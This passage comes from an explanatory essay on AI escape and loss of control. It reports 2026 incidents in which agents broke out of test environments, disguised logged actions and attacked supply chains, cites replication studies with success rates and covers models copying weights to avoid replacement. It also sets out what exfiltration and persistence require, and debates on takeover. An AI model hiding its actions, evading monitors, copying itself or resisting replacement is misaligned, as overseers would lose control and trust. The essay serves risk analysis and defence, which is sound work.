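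Some agents tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their recorded actions as different ones in about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both may be true if OpenAI keeps a separate log that the agents couldn't reach, but anyone relying on transcripts would want to know which log they are reading.

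The outside investigation had limits. Its three authors spent six days on site, studied only part of the period and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit they worried that harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions and have published far more about this attack than outsiders usually learn about a company's failures.

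### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in simulation

A simulated internet lets evaluators repeat such situations without putting anyone at risk. In September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target uses.)

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes figures from OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI also found about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

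One possible explanation is that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at respecting clearly marked boundaries, but also more capable of a long, indirect attack when the task leaves room for one. Earlier models may have attempted fewer supply-chain attacks partly because they were worse at them. If so, calling the newer model "better aligned" is too broad. A company that relies on its good behaviour would have to know whether its own agents will face clearly marked boundaries or tasks that leave room for an indirect attack.

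A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation of its results. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it detects a test, so AISI's simulation would understate the danger. But Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package because it had concluded that nothing around it was real, and if GPT-6 Astra reasoned the same way, the simulation could overstate the danger. A comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rate for any one of them, but it could also mislead if one model is better at spotting a simulation.

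### What the companies and AISI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and locked away the saved versions. It removed the software service from the test environment and required stronger isolation for risky work, with two independent layers of network controls. It required two layers because a single unknown flaw had defeated the old arrangement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company later introduced encryption of saved versions, stricter isolation and monitoring of tool use for that model.

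The most useful change may be to the rules for staff. In June the people on call saw something strange and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, if the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and it will interrupt some harmless experiments. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

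Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It promised to monitor tests continuously and check its suppliers' work more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training and organisational changes. Irregular is preparing guidance on running such tests securely. AISI now requires its evaluators to justify internet access each time, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate or review the worst.

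OpenAI calls the alignment of its models the primary lever, with monitoring in addition, while AISI says good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. AISI's position seems safer to plan around, since models with safety training tested their boundaries for days on end over the summer. But its standard is hard to meet, because models keep getting better at finding flaws in the software that contains them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in one internal test.

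Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting, has a similar problem. OpenAI has greatly expanded this monitoring and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is believable, because those agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But according to Campus Technology, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

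## Is one failure enough?

Constraints failed repeatedly in 2026 without causing a catastrophe. This may seem to refute the people who say that one failure is enough, but they could mean any of three things:

- AI systems will get many chances to escape, and only one attempt has to succeed.
- One uncontained instance, a running copy that its operators can no longer stop, can cause a catastrophe by itself.
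- A catastrophe would leave people no second chance to learn from their mistakes.

Even if only one attempt to escape has to succeed, one uncontained instance may not be able to cause a catastrophe. A burglar who tries every door in town will probably find one unlocked, but that doesn't let him rob every house. In July, OpenAI's agents needed only one way out of their test environment. Once outside, they stole passwords, code and some data.

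Whether humanity would get a second chance depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Extinction rules one out by definition, and a permanent takeover nearly does. An accident that killed 51 people could meet California's definition of a catastrophe, but there would still be a second chance because other people could investigate what went wrong.

### How small chances add up

Suppose that each run of an AI agent has a chance *p* of ending in an escape. The chance that the agent stays within its limits is then 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that it does so in all *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one escape is

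1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance of an escape in each run, is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Batches of 1,000 runs would average one escape each, but some would include two or three and others none.

| Number of runs | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% |
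| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 63% |

Running a system a thousand times as often cancels out a thousandfold improvement in its constraints. To keep the chance of any escape in a million runs below 1%, a company would need the chance of an escape in each run to be below about 1 in 100 million. Showing this with reasonable confidence would take about 300 million test runs without an escape.

The same arithmetic made it implausible that an AI could get 10,000 human helpers to keep a secret. It puts whoever needs every trial to go well at a disadvantage, and here that is the company running the agents.

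Many runs, such as translating a menu, give an AI no real opportunity to escape, so counting all of them would exaggerate the danger. The value of *p* can also rise over time as models get better at finding flaws, or fall as people fix known flaws.

### From an escape to a catastrophe

An escape leads to a catastrophe only if several other things also go wrong. *The chances in this table are invented* to show how the steps combine.

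| Step | Chance, given the previous step | Expected number in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| The system escapes | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| It then evades all efforts to contain it | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| It then causes a catastrophe | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the three chances gives 1 in 10 million for each run. Over a million runs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

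In this example, people would almost certainly face at least one uncontained instance, but they would still avoid a catastrophe about nine times out of ten.

The overall risk depends heavily on the three chances. Tripling each of them would raise it to 93%, and dividing each by three would lower it to under 0.4%. Nobody knows any of these chances to within a factor of three, so a precise figure for the overall risk deserves little trust.

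Much of the dispute is about the last step. If any uncontained instance would cause a catastrophe, the last 1 in 100 becomes a certainty and the total rises from 9.5% to 99.995%. The chance also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, since an uncontained instance is far more likely to do a billion dollars of damage than to kill everyone.

### When copies fail together

The formula assumes that each run's result is independent of the others. But copies of a model have the same weights, so a prompt or situation that makes one copy misbehave may do the same to the others. This is an example of common-cause failure.

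If 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping, and their escapes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one escapes. If they all share one flaw and encounter its trigger at the same time, there is a 99.9% chance that none escapes and a 0.1% chance that all of them do. The average number of escapes is one in both cases. But a security team that could easily contain one escaped copy might be helpless against a thousand, so the 1 in 100 chance of evading containment would no longer apply.

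Real copies fall in between because their tasks, instructions and random choices differ. In July, for example, only some of the OpenAI agents that found one another joined the attack.

Safeguards are also weaker when they can fail from a common cause. If three safeguards each miss 1 attack in 100 and they fail independently, all three miss 1 attack in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw defeats all three, they all fail about 1 time in 1,000, and a fourth safeguard with the same flaw would hardly help. For example, a company might use one copy of a model to monitor another, but the monitor could have the same blind spots as the copy it monitors.

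### How little a clean record proves

Suppose ten AI systems have escaped and none has caused a catastrophe. If each escape has a chance *r* of causing one, the chance of ten harmless escapes is (1 − r)¹⁰. This is 5% when *r* is about 26%, so ten harmless escapes rule out only rates above 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 harmless escapes, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

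Even this assumes that the ten escapes are a fair sample of future ones. The cases from 2026 are not, because most of them happened in hacking tests, they include only escapes that somebody noticed, and future models will be more capable.

A clean record is even weaker evidence that the risk of human extinction is low. Nobody would be alive to check the record after an extinction, so anyone who checks it will find it clean, however high the risk was.

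But 26% isn't a sensible estimate, because we would also see ten harmless escapes if the true rate were zero. We can learn more from what the escaped agents were trying to do and what they could have done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and reading their messages taught investigators more than counting harmless escapes could.

### Could one instance do it alone?

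Yudkowsky made his best-known argument for this in *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. He describes several systems that he thinks would be dangerous enough. One gets onto the internet without permission and pays a person to mix the ingredients for nanotechnology. Another breaks into other people's computers and uses them to build an AI smarter than itself. A single instance might therefore become much more powerful after escaping. But each example assumes a system "smart enough" to do these things, so the argument doesn't show that today's agents could.

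The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that rapid doom from a single failure is very unlikely. He says it would happen if somebody magically received an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, or make it pursue the intended aims. In reality, he argues, other AI systems would come first. By the time one system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, others would have either killed people in more mundane ways or greatly advanced human research.

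Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and this training selects against a system that holds back. Developers would therefore see slightly less impressive inventions before nanotechnology.

Christiano rejects the story of a lone instance, but he still thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup.

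Kraus adds that there could be billions of highly capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some of them might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate against humanity. Kraus thinks that even imperfect alignment might prevent such cooperation. His argument is stronger if the agents come from several developers, because copies of the escaped model might share whatever flaw made it dangerous. His argument doesn't settle whether people and their AI systems could stop an escaped instance.

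### The first critical try

In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky also makes the usual argument that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again. He thinks people might find out what works within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts, but that nobody would be left to try again after this failure.

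Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems first. He worries that the lessons may not carry over, because developers have to train and test systems too weak to kill them. Some problems may appear only at higher levels of ability, or come back after developers thought they had fixed them. One such problem is an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive its developers. He reasons that if this problem appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it.

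In the book's online resources, he and Soares compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus doubts there is a clean break between safe and deadly systems. Kraus suggests they may be assuming that machine intelligence will jump at some threshold, as human intelligence did when our ancestors' brains grew several times larger than a chimpanzee's. Without a jump, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

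Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try, but he says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that nothing useful can be learned beforehand. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, try to meet standards for understanding how a model works, and study deception before it becomes dangerous. He also expects developers to keep training AI as its intelligence gradually increases, which would avoid a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones.

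He is more worried about institutions. A company can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve the problem before it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2026 with *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Readers argued at length about whether Christiano and others had misrepresented him. One reader thought the real disagreement was about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and that the post had no argument that could settle it. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had never said people could learn nothing in advance, and that the question was whether they could learn enough.

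Both readers seem to be right. Christiano's criticism is a little unfair to the 2022 list, which plainly says that weaker systems can teach us a lot, but Yudkowsky doesn't measure how much carries over to stronger ones. The 2026 tests support both sides. OpenAI learned a lot from agents that misbehaved openly, but GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour in one of OpenAI's tests didn't carry over to AISI's simulation.

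The same discussion distinguishes having only one try from being likely to fail. France built the Maginot Line to stop another German invasion and had no chance to rebuild it after the defeat of 1940. But as one reader pointed out, the German plan was also a single attempt, and it worked. Having no second chance makes failure much worse, but it doesn't determine how likely failure is.

Another reader used the Chernobyl disaster to show that warnings may not be enough. According to this reader, at least two people had worked out beforehand how that type of reactor could explode, and described it in classified reports. The authorities decided a technical fix was too expensive and relied on a rule in the operating manual, but the control room didn't display the number operators needed to follow it. If this account is accurate, the main failure was institutional, the kind Christiano fears with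 AI.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues conclude that society will probably lose control of AI eventually if it reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, an advanced AI has, or could get, enough ability, access and resources to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Society could reach this state because people loosen an AI's limits or because the AI gets around them.

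Stix and colleagues identify two kinds of trigger for a loss of control: misalignment and "pure malfunction", in which a system with the right aims stops working properly. They give a harmless example of malfunction, in which early GPT models were asked about an odd string of letters and explained the word "distribute" instead. To permanently avoid a loss of control, people would have to prevent both kinds of trigger for as long as they used such systems. Stix and colleagues conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" because nobody can guarantee this.

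They don't estimate any probabilities, but their conclusion depends on them. A constant yearly risk of 1% adds up to 63% over a century. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, however, the total never exceeds

1% × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2%

A risk that never reaches zero can still add up to a small total if people reduce it quickly enough. Most malfunctions are also harmless, even when a system has the access to do damage.

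The conclusion is more convincing for small disasters than for large ones. Stix and colleagues count anything above $1.4 billion of damage as a loss of control. Widespread use of powerful AI may well cause a cyberattack that expensive eventually, but that doesn't make extinction likely.

Stix and colleagues also describe a "suspended" loss of control, one that will happen but hasn't yet. An AI might still be gathering resources, or safeguards might be holding it back, and people might not know which. This is a good reason not to relax after a few quiet years, but it also makes the argument hard to test, because even a century without trouble could count as suspension. They appeal to the precautionary principle to argue that people should plan as though a loss of control will happen, which is reasonable advice but not evidence that one will. They think strong safeguards might keep it suspended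 indefinitely, although every change in an AI's abilities or access would bring new risks.

### Four layers that would all have to fail

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other direction by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection:

1. *Technical plateau*: the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
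2. *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
3. *Alignment*: powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
4. *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Humanity survives if any one layer works, so destruction requires all four to fail. By destruction they mean extinction, near-extinction or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, within a few thousand years. To find its probability, they multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Their examples give very different results:

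| Imaginary forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These results are correct, but the paper makes two mistakes elsewhere. For a forecaster who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, Cappelen and colleagues put the chance of destruction between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75⁴. They also say that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. The optimist considers it only about three times as likely, and 6,561 is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction.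 Neither mistake affects the paper's conclusion that the chance of destruction is probably at least 5%.

A bigger danger is that readers will judge each layer separately and then multiply the results. The method requires the chance that oversight works *after* alignment has failed, when people would be overseeing AI systems that might resist them. If a moderate optimist gives oversight only a 20% chance in those conditions, the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 10%.

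The layers also don't remove the problem of repeated trials, because oversight has to keep working for thousands of years. A yearly failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about a 95% chance of at least one failure over 3,000 years. To keep that chance below 5%, the yearly rate would have to be roughly 1 in 60,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could achieve a rate that low, since shutdown switches break and human supervisors make mistakes. AI might help make other AI safer, but they expect new abilities to exceed what the safeguards can handle from time to time. If they are right, the yearly risk wouldn't keep halving, and even brief dangerous periods could add up.

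This timescale also limits how much protection an AI's dependence on human industry can provide. Cappelen and colleagues allow for additional layers, and one that worked half the time would halve every result in the table. Dependence might be such a layer for a few decades. But even Lee, who is sceptical about robots, expects AI to become self-sufficient in about fifty years, so dependence would be unlikely to protect anyone for thousands of years.

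A disaster short of extinction could give people a second chance by persuading them to ban more powerful AI. In one scenario from a paper by Cappelen and colleagues, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one saves its victims and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They suggest preparing to use any accidents or near misses to win support for a ban.

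They expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is large, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to blame on something engineers could easily fix. The incidents of 2026 were small, and the companies responded mainly by fixing the faults that allowed them. Even a very high death toll may not be enough, since cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them.

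## Could an AI that has escaped be stopped?

An agent can act far outside its limits and still be easy to switch off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face over the internet, but they ran on OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Stopping a system is much harder if a copy of its weights is running on computers that its developer doesn't control.

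### What an escaped system would need

Autonomous replication is when an AI copies itself onto new machines without human help. The AI Security Institute divides it into four parts. The AI has to obtain resources such as money, get its weights out, install them on other computers and stay there for a long time. People could interfere with each part, but different people would have to do so for each one.

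| What the system needs | How people could deny it | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of its weights | Limits and alarms on data that leaves the servers | The developer |
| Computers that can run the copy | Identity checks on customers, and repairs to machines that intruders could take over | Cloud companies and everyone else who owns suitable machines |
| Money | Fraud checks and frozen accounts | Banks and payment companies |
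| Time without discovery | Monitoring, and quick sharing of warnings | Network owners, security companies and the police |

The developer controls only the first row, and the defence is strongest there because the file of weights is so large. A model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte at one byte each, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over two hours. If the developer let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold the weights, the copy would take a hundred days, giving staff much more time to notice. A company that sends answers to millions of customers would have to set such a limit carefully, since those answers leave its network too.

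Once a copy is running elsewhere, people have to search for it on machines they don't own. A large model needs data-centre processors, so there are fewer places to look than for an ordinary computer virus. But there are millions of these processors, and a copy that pays its bills looks much like any other customer. Even a developer can lose track of its own systems, as OpenAI did with one version of the model behind the July attack. An escaped system would eventually need new chips, but that wouldn't help much in an emergency because a processor can last for years.

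The Conficker worm, a self-copying program that appeared in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and internet authorities blocked the addresses it took instructions from, so its makers could do little with it. But nobody managed to clean every machine, and copies were still turning up a decade later. Conficker shows that software can persist for years without causing a catastrophe. An escaped AI could be worse because it could decide what to do next without instructions from outside.

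### What replication tests have found

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a threat in its own right. When the AI Security Institute later introduced RepliBench, its set of replication tests, it found that the five models it tried posed no credible threat of rogue replication, though they succeeded at many of the tasks involved.

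Scores then rose quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

The tests used simplified versions of the real tasks and measured each one separately. An escaped system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of five steps, its chance of completing all five would be about 8%. At the time, the institute considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

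*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative", its lowest grade, because the two studies it reviewed had conflicting results. It covers systems only up to mid-2025, and acknowledges that the most realistic test may be impossible to run responsibly. Nobody should release a self-copying AI onto the internet to see whether it survives, so even good evidence will leave some doubt.

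*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that combined these steps, run by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit. The researchers told agents to break into a practice server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that turns it into an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Many models sometimes refused to take part, and the published success rates exclude those runs, so this table gives the rates with and without them.

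| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
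| Qwen3.6-27B (free to download) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. Their results show that they could set up an AI on a machine they had broken into, but not that they could steal their own weights from Anthropic or OpenAI. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human help, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy could have continued.

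The targets were easy, each with one deliberate weakness and no defences, and the agents had instructions to replicate. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares many such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks people will soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's experiment doesn't show this, but it does show that the ability to replicate is growing fast, since Opus's success rate on the same task rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

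It is less clear whether a model would try to replicate without instructions. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their operators would replace them. These findings can both be true, because the experiment gave the models a reason to copy themselves.

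Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals deliberately using such agents. A criminal could supply the money, the first machines and the instruction to spread, which would remove several of the obstacles in the tests. Victims would face much the same software whether it had escaped or someone had released it.

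Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards at one of its main safety levels. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer holds up a release. These changes seem badly timed, though there may be good reasons for them, since replication does harm only when combined with other abilities.

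An AI can also run without permission inside its developer's data centre, without moving its weights elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make these deployments highly robust against a determined effort to remove them. It expected this to change substantially within months.

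That conclusion deserves some weight because METR had unusually good access. But the companies could withdraw silently and remove private information from the report. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main conclusion.

### Removing copies faster than they spread

Defenders don't have to prevent every copy from reproducing. If each copy makes an average of *R* further copies before somebody removes it, the outbreak will die out as long as *R* stays below 1. Counting the first copy, one escape then leads to an average total of

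1 ÷ (1 − R)

copies. That is two copies if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 2, the tenth round of copying adds 1,024 by itself. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number to judge whether a disease will spread.

In Palisade's tests of a larger Qwen model, copies that an agent had installed made a working copy of themselves in 9% of runs against a second target. At that rate, *R* would exceed 1 only if each copy made more than 11 attempts before it was removed. Each failed attempt could also alert someone. The success rate would probably be even lower on monitored machines, and *R* would fall as owners fixed the weaknesses the copies used. But *R* could rise if the copies told one another what worked, as the agents on OpenAI's improvised message board did.

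Keeping *R* below 1 doesn't remove a copy that hides and makes no others. A large outbreak is also hard to end completely, because defenders must find every copy. If they had an independent 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, they would find all of them only about once in 23,000 tries. A developer that needs every run of an agent to go well has the same problem.

Defenders probably gain an advantage over time, though. An escaped copy doesn't improve unless it can train itself or get hold of a newer model, which takes far more computing power than hiding does. Meanwhile, the people looking for it get better tools every few months. A copy that was among the most capable systems in the world when it escaped might be fairly ordinary two years later. This advantage won't help much if the copy can do its damage in the first week.

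### Weights that anyone can download

A model with openly released weights doesn't need to escape, because anybody can download and run it. Its developer can't take it back, because deleting the file from a website doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded. Meta couldn't take back its LLaMA model after somebody leaked it in March 2023, about a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove it, but copies kept circulating.

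In a few of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine. The defence in the first row of the table, keeping the weights in, doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Developers can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that users can remove these safeguards quickly and cheaply. It also credits openness with letting more people build on a model and examine it independently. Closed models are easier to monitor, and their developers can update the safeguards or cut off a user.

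In late 2025 the institute used other organisations' data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure came from the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, and the eight-month figure from METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. The figures may differ because open models struggle more with long tasks, or because their developers concentrated on well-known tests, in which case the four-month figure understates the gap. The gap narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025, but whether it has narrowed or widened since then depends on the measure.

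Safeguards on the best closed models can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably by less than a year. The institute points out that people can use this time to strengthen their defences before the ability becomes cheap and widespread. How much the delay helps depends on how much they get done. A software company can fix a flaw in a few days, but a hospital with old equipment may still not have installed the fix a year later.

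### Would other AIs protect people?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects good AI systems to stop bad ones. This seems plausible at first sight, because far more people want to protect their computers than to attack everyone else's, and the defenders have more money and machines. They can also ask the police for help and work openly with other companies, while an escaped system has to hide.

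Steven Byrnes, who proposed the scenario of an AI surviving on salvaged hardware, disagrees. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that even powerful, well-behaved artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would in many situations fail to protect people from out-of-control ones.

The first is that attacking may take fewer resources than defending, because an attacker can choose one weak target while defenders have to cover every important one. Several layers of protection don't solve this if success in one field is enough for a takeover. For example, if an AI could release a sufficiently deadly pathogen, even excellent protection for banks and power grids wouldn't prevent the deaths it caused.

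Defenders also need people's trust. A defensive AI that could search the world's computers and shut down whatever looked dangerous would be extremely dangerous if its aims were wrong. Its owners would sensibly limit what it could do, whereas an out-of-control AI would have no owners limiting it. The defensive AI's owners might also be least willing to remove its limits when they most needed to.

The law restricts defenders as well. If an escaped AI is running on a rented server in another country, a company can't lawfully break in to delete it. It has to persuade the server's owner or the local police to act, and the AI can move in the meantime. Governments can sometimes get a court's permission to act without asking the owner first, as the FBI did in 2021 when it removed hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers. But that order covered one known set of tools in one country, and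 an AI might change its methods before a court approved the request.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He considers more extreme measures: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, creating a friendly AGI that people could not correct or switch off, or building an enormous defence system after an AI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, and that mistakes in carrying them out could be disastrous.

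His argument concerns systems far more capable than Qwen3.6-27B, and it is stronger for some kinds of attack than for others. When someone fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone can easily copy the fix, and AI can help find such flaws before attackers do. Vaccines are slower, because people have to develop, manufacture and distribute them while the disease spreads. Good AI systems might therefore do quite well against an AI that attacks computers but much worse against one that has helped start a pandemic.

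### Has technology changed the balance before?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok draws a more reassuring conclusion from history. He argues that the offence-defence balance, meaning how much it costs to attack compared with what it costs to defend, has rarely shifted much, even during technological revolutions. He gives three examples:

- The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware still haven't taken over the internet or destroyed a large share of its economic value.
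- The rate at which people died in wars varied a great deal between 1400 and 2013, but it shows almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to airstrikes.
- The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable increase in biological attacks.

Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defense is stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacks easier therefore helps and threatens the same people. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs a lot of evidence.

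The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Deaths in war don't measure the balance between offence and defence, because they also depend on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes this point with the First World War, in which strong defences led to a long war and many deaths. Cheap genome reading is quite recent, and an attacker would need to make a pathogen, not only read its genes.

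In the cybersecurity example, the balance may have shifted a long way towards defenders. In the Second World War, teams of brilliant people could break an enemy's codes. Today anyone can download free encryption software that, as far as outsiders know, no government can break. Online shopping would hardly be possible without it. If technology had favoured attackers instead, people would have put fewer valuable things online, and criminals might have stolen much the same share. So the balance can shift a great deal without showing up in Tabarrok's data, but his critics can't assume that the next shift will favour attackers.

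The essay's most important reply is that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. Powerful states have often conquered or wiped out weaker ones, and a later return to a balance of power did not help the people who had lost. An AI that found a decisive advantage would also have a strong reason to use it before people caught up.

Tabarrok's explanation for the stability may not apply to AI either. An AI that poisoned the air would not have to protect itself from the poison, because it doesn't breathe. But the essay adds that the AI would have to manage without human labour, so this reply is much weaker while people still run the power stations.

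The essay also argues that the worst wars have become deadlier, since none before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide in a year. A reader suggests instead that countries now fight their wars at the same time, and that the wars are not necessarily more destructive for those involved. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but barely affected the global figure, while the world wars involved much of the planet at once. An AI that spread through connected networks could likewise do damage in many countries at once.

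Tabarrok's history is a good reason to doubt that AI will make attackers permanently stronger everywhere. It is much weaker evidence about whether one attacker could win during a short period of advantage, and no record of human wars could settle that question.

### What officials did in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how American officials might respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. RAND ran it four times in 2025 with 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

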